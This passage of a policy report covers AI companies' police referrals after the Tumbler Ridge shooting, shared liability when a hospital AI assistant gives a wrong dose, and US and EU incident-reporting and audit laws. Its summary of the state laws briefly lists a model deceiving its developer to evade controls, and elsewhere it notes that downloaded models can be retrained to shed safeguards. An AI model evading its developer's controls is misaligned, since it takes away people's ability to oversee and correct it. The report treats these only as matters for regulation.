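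How the company reached its decision is in dispute. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026), a Canadian broadcaster, that staff had considered a referral and decided against one. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement from Edelson, a law firm that sues OpenAI, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

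The ban was weak containment. It removed one account, but the person kept using ChatGPT through another, and it gave nobody in Tumbler Ridge any warning. We don't know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented an attack almost eight months later.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. Some of these changes seem to predate the attack, since O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter. But the letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts OpenAI had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold for referring users to the police should apply the new threshold to cases it recently decided not to refer, starting with those that came closest to the old one.

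The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. By April, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it had added a further stage of investigation for serious cases, in which mental health and behavioural experts help assess the risk. In December it added warnings within chats and temporary account pauses, which it can use before banning a user.

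Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues in court that it had no legal duty to warn the police, and rejects any comparison with a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The company says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and it counts more than 1,800 refusals by the model and more than 500 suggestions of professional help. These figures may be a fair defence of how the model behaved. They also suggest that counting refusals per user would have provided a useful alarm, although many of the refusals may have come after the ban.

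British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat records with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI later asked the court to keep the quoted chats sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and a law on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed only small redactions and noted that neither the police nor the province's agencies had asked for secrecy, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

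### When to alert the police

Reporting a user's threat to law enforcement can lead to prosecution. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida wrote to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him in May. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he had also been harassing the woman with calls and messages, and that he pleaded guilty to three charges in August. He received eight years' probation.

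It is uncertain whether he would have attacked her. He told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The referral was also slow to reach the people who could protect her. Federal agents gave the chats to the local sheriff in May, well after the deadline the man had set. The file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so the officers couldn't tell from it whether the chatbot had calmed or encouraged him.

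Other reports concern people who may never have meant any harm. In August 2026, a user told Anthropic's Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic informed the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and in early September a local newspaper reported that police had neither arrested nor charged him. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticises Anthropic for publishing no threshold for such referrals. The delay of more than three days is also hard to defend, because a threat serious enough to report to the police should not have waited until after the weekend.

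Most reports to the police may be wrong, as with a guardrail's blocks, because real attackers are rare. Suppose reviewers examine 5,000 flagged accounts, 5 of which belong to people who will attack someone. If they refer 4 of the 5 and 1 percent of the others, they will send the police about 54 names, about 50 of them wrong. That might still be worthwhile if an officer can clear most of these people with a few questions. It looks much worse if armed police arrive at a novelist's home, or if the referral deters a frightened person from asking for help again.

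Privacy is therefore partly a safety concern. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats against others. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police at the time, citing the privacy of the conversations. It makes sense to treat the two kinds of case differently. A person at risk of suicide may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will hear of it, and a friend or a crisis line is often a better first contact than a police officer. A threat against another person endangers a victim who had no say.

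A company should refer a credible risk of serious violence against others to the police even if the user has named no date. If even one reviewer has doubts, someone with no stake in the product should give a second opinion, and whoever decides against a referral should record why. The police should receive the surrounding conversation, including the model's replies, but not years of unrelated chats. The company also needs enough staff to make these decisions in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

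OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The total alone can't show whether OpenAI's threshold for referring cases is too high or too low. To show that, the company would also have to publish how many cases its reviewers considered and what the police found, and have outside experts re-examine a sample of the cases it chose not to refer. It plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027.

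## Who answers for a deployed system, and to whom

In the Raine and Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI had developed the model, run the service and kept the logs, so the families at least knew whom to ask. But many organisations build an assistant from several companies' products. When it harms someone, each company may be able to explain only part of what happened, and the injured person may have no contract with most of them.

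### One wrong dose and five parties

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft the medication instructions that patients take home. The hospital bought access to the assistant's language model, which runs on a cloud company's servers. Another supplier's guardrail checks each draft, and a nurse approves it. A patient with weak kidneys goes home with instructions to take the normal dose of a drug instead of a reduced one, and falls ill.

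| Party | Can see | Can change | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its test results and the model's update history | The weights and trained refusals | The patient's record and illness |
| Cloud host | Outages, routing and the model version that ran | Servers, capacity and how long its logs last | Whether the dose was right |
| Guardrail supplier | The drafts it received and their scores | The classifier and its default threshold | What the nurse changed afterwards |
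| Hospital | The patient's record, the retrieved documents, the approval and the outcome | Instructions, documents, permissions and whether to use the assistant at all | Changes inside the model or on the host's servers |
| Patient | The printed instructions and the symptoms | Almost nothing, except by complaining | Nearly everything else |

There are many possible causes. The kidney test result may have reached the database too late, or the nurse may have had 30 seconds to check a full page. The hospital can investigate both by itself. But it needs other companies' records to find out whether the developer updated the model that week, the host cut the input short, or the guardrail timed out. When Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, even a customer with perfect logs could have seen only that the answers were getting worse.

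An investigation can fail even if nobody hides anything. The developer can truthfully report that the model answered sensibly given its input, and the guardrail supplier can truthfully report that the draft contained nothing forbidden. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, draws on NIST's findings to warn that such gaps in information can obscure who is accountable.

### What the contracts should cover

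The hospital can close most of these gaps before it signs anything.

| Gap | Contract term or shared record | Named owner |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes without warning | A fixed version, and 30 days' notice before the developer replaces it | The hospital's head of clinical software |
| The host deletes its logs before the patient complains | Logs kept for a year, and longer once the hospital asks | The host's incident manager |
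| A guardrail that timed out looks like one that passed the draft | A separate "not checked" result in every log | The guardrail supplier's service manager |
| Nobody can match the companies' logs | One request number that every company records | The hospital's head of clinical software |
| Suppliers never learn about harm | A monthly list of confirmed errors, without patients' names | The hospital's patient safety officer |
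| Each company waits for another to tell the patient | A duty on the hospital to explain the error and offer a remedy | The medical director |

The owners need authority as well as a job title. The patient safety officer, for example, should be able to switch off the assistant at night without waiting for a supplier to agree. The contracts should also let the hospital show the records to the patient, a court or a regulator, which an ordinary confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent.

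The companies can settle by contract which of them finally pays, but the patient should not have to work that out first. The hospital chose the assistant and knows the patient, so it should answer to the patient and then recover the cost from whichever supplier was at fault.

A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer. The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, will help in some cases. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must have a written agreement with its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to follow the law.

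Anyone who turns an existing system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must tell them about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that the system must not be changed in this way. A hospital that ignored this restriction could take on all the provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

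### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

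In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

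Most of the evidence came from the customer, who had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Its defence based on contract terms failed because it didn't supply them. It also produced no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, and Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. Failing to produce records therefore did not protect Air Canada. But a customer without a screenshot would have had a much weaker case, so companies should let people download their conversations.

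Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada decision did not come from a court. It also depended on carelessness, so it does not make a company liable for every chatbot error. Air Canada might have done better if it had shown that it tested the chatbot thoroughly. The decision leaves open how much testing would be enough and whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier.

In the later AlienChat criminal case, the Chinese court likewise blamed the application's developers. The pending lawsuits against OpenAI test a different situation, because OpenAI both developed the model and runs the product.

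### When anyone can download the model

The hospital could depend less on its suppliers by downloading a model's weights and running them on its own servers. It would then hold nearly all the evidence, and could keep the exact version that produced the wrong dose, rerun the case and give an auditor a copy. To prove the copy was unaltered, it could calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hash the developer had published.

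The hospital would also take on work that the developer or host had been doing. A developer that cannot observe use cannot suspend a dangerous user or replace a faulty version. It can publish a warning, but the hospital has to notice and act on it. Other people can retrain their copies to stop refusing requests, and a copy has guardrails outside the model only if the person running it installs them.

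Rare failures are also harder to recognise when each hospital runs its own downloaded copy of a model. Suppose the model gets the dose wrong in one set of instructions out of 50,000, and 200 hospitals each produce 10,000 sets a year, for a total of about 40 wrong doses a year. A developer that hosted the model for all of them, and received their error reports, could see a pattern. With downloaded copies, each hospital has only about an 18 percent chance of seeing even one case in a year, and a hospital that does see one may dismiss it as a fluke. To find the pattern, the hospitals would need a shared register of failures that recorded the model's version and the type of error but no patient details.

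New York and Illinois treat making a frontier model available to copy or modify as deploying it, so a developer that releases weights still has to publish a report about the model. But it has to report an incident only if it learns of one. New York's law also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The governor's memo on the original bill discussed incident reports about modified models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

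The European Union exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement described above, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a developer would reach an agreement with the thousands of strangers who download its model, although a licence might contain some of the necessary terms.

Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards should bear most of the blame for what follows. The developer should still answer for what it could have known at release, such as whether a few hours of retraining would remove the safeguards. It can test for that without observing users.

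### Records that an outsider can use

A long log may still be useless to an investigator from outside the hospital, who first has to reconstruct the assistant as it was on the day of the error, with the same versions of the model, instructions, guardrail and documents. The hospital can practise this by trying to rerun an old case every few months. The exercise will fail if the developer has retired the old model, so the contract should cover how long old versions remain available.

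The investigator also needs the reasons for important decisions. If the hospital chose to let a nurse approve 100 drafts an hour, the record should include who decided this, what evidence they had and any objections they overruled. The decision-maker should write this down at the time, because an explanation written after a lawsuit begins is much less convincing.

Outsiders must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered the log. One method links each record to the one before it. If rᵢ is a record and H is a function that calculates a hash, the hospital stores

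hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash. The hospital could still hide a change by recalculating the entire chain, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. If anyone then altered an earlier record, the recalculated hash would not match the one the outside body holds. This method can't show that a record was true when somebody entered it, or reveal an event the software never recorded.

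The patient should have access to the instructions and the relevant records, and get an explanation in plain language. An auditor needs to choose which cases to examine, including ones nobody complained about, because a hospital that picked the sample could leave out its worst cases. Regulators may need the suppliers' records too.

The hospital should disclose error rates as well as counts of its own activity, such as the number of drafts its guardrail blocked. Suppose a pharmacist checks 600 randomly chosen sets of approved instructions and finds 3 with a wrong dose. The error rate is 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.5 percent. If the hospital issues 20,000 sets a month, about 20 to 290 patients a month are getting a wrong dose. That estimate is imprecise, but it would still give the hospital's board good reason to act.

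### What four laws require

Europe's rules on monitoring and incidents apply to high-risk systems, while three US states regulate the developers of frontier models. New York's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and California's SB 53 use the same threshold. All three states place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

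| | EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Start | Formally August 2026, in practice December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
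| Trigger | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as California | Same as California |
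| Maximum penalty | Set by each country, with separate rules for the EU's AI Office | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |

In New York and Illinois, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury.
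- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

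California's definition is much the same. Neither the wrong dose nor the bank's wrong fee would normally qualify. These laws make developers answer to a state for very rare disasters, but they do little for an injured customer. According to the National Law Review, private individuals can't sue a company for violating SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws don't create a right to sue either, though both leave rights under other laws intact. An injured person would have to rely on a claim like the negligence claim Moffatt won.

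The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The deadlines depend on what a company knows. The New York governor's memo of December 2025 would have started the 72 hours once the developer had determined that an incident had occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. Under the amended law, the 72 hours also start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by postponing a formal decision, although it can still avoid forming the belief by not looking for incidents.

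### What Europe will require of the hospital's supplier

European rules cover harm to a single person, so they fit the hospital better. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data may come from deployers. Providers must include their monitoring plan in the technical documentation, but the article does not require them to publish error rates. The Commission must issue guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

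The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than the deadlines in the table. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before doing anything to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that plans to test a repair should therefore preserve the faulty version first.

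Hospitals that deploy an AI system may have to report incidents themselves. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, on the Commission's draft guidance, explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example when it gets no answer within 24 hours. Authorities must act within seven days of a report, and Latham & Watkins include product recalls among the possible measures.

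The July 2026 amendment postponed only part of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for certain regulated products, including medical devices. Providers will therefore have little to report under Article 73 until those rules take effect. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

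Whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk depends partly on its function. Under the amendment, a feature is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used only for convenience or efficiency. If the assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The wrong dose would instead fall under the rules for reporting injuries from medical devices.

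Member states set the penalties in most cases. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems, such as general chatbots, whose developer also built the underlying model, though not medical devices. It can inspect offices, question staff, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its records. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The Office must publish its decisions.

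Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Office. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) mentions this duty but does not cover it.

### The Illinois audits

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 would also have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, after a delay to let the auditing industry grow. The final law has no such requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

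From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. In a report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material departure from the law's requirements and explain the reasons. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

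The audit is limited to whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and the law's other rules on frameworks and disclosure. It doesn't measure how often the developer's guardrails fail. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the job again next year. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, and the state receives only the redacted report. Even so, somebody outside the company will have to sign a judgement on documents that the public can't see, a requirement that neither California nor New York has.

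### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, requires organisations seeking certification to document how they monitor their systems, as Gauci notes. NIST's recommendations on incidents and the Singapore banks' handbook are also voluntary. Without agreed metrics for monitoring, a certificate can show that the hospital's supplier has a monitoring process, but not that its system has a low error rate.

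A voluntary standard can become binding if a hospital writes it into a contract. New York and Illinois also require large developers to describe how they incorporate standards into their safety frameworks, and can penalise them for not following those frameworks. A developer that commits to a particular standard in its framework may therefore have to pay a penalty if it doesn't follow that standard.

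### A shield against blame, or evidence

One criticism of guardrails and paperwork is that they can protect the company better than they protect its customers. After the wrong dose is given, the supplier can point to its filters and its certificate, and the hospital can blame the nurse who clicked "approve", even though the nurse may have had the least power to prevent the error. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, make a related complaint about New York's AI law. In their reading, the governor softened it by letting companies that report an incident distinguish between what they controlled and what others did.

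Companies also write many of the promises that regulators hold them to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 sets a low bar, according to Fortune (2026). Each company chooses its own safety plan, may revise it, and only has to follow it and be truthful about it. A vague plan is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may reward vagueness. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer can also weaken its plan and publish the change, with a justification, up to 30 days later.

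Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its written promises and records. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but had not announced an investigation. OpenAI's published framework had made a specific accusation possible, but the accusation had not yet led to any consequences.

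The lawsuits against OpenAI provide stronger support for this reply. The Raine family's case relies heavily on 377 flags that the company's own software allegedly produced. OpenAI's defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases also draws on records, including its count of more than 1,800 refusals. Plaintiffs and the company can therefore both use the same logs as evidence. A court can weigh both uses only if it gets the full record, and British Columbia complained that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chats.

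Documents should count in a company's favour if they show real care. If the hospital's supplier measured its system's error rate every month and acted when it rose, a court should take that into account. It should give much less weight to a monitoring policy that nobody followed. Compliance with the New York and Illinois laws is not a complete defence, because both expressly add to the duties under other laws.

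A company may also decide it is safer not to keep records. The Moffatt decision discourages this a little, since missing evidence counted against the airline. A duty to collect data, as in Article 72, is a better remedy because it applies before anyone sues.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the reply better than the criticism on one point, because records have helped outsiders make detailed accusations. It does not yet show that the new laws lead to penalties or safer systems. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028. California must start publishing annual summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but these will be anonymous, so a hospital will be able to read that an incident occurred without learning whether its supplier's model was involved.
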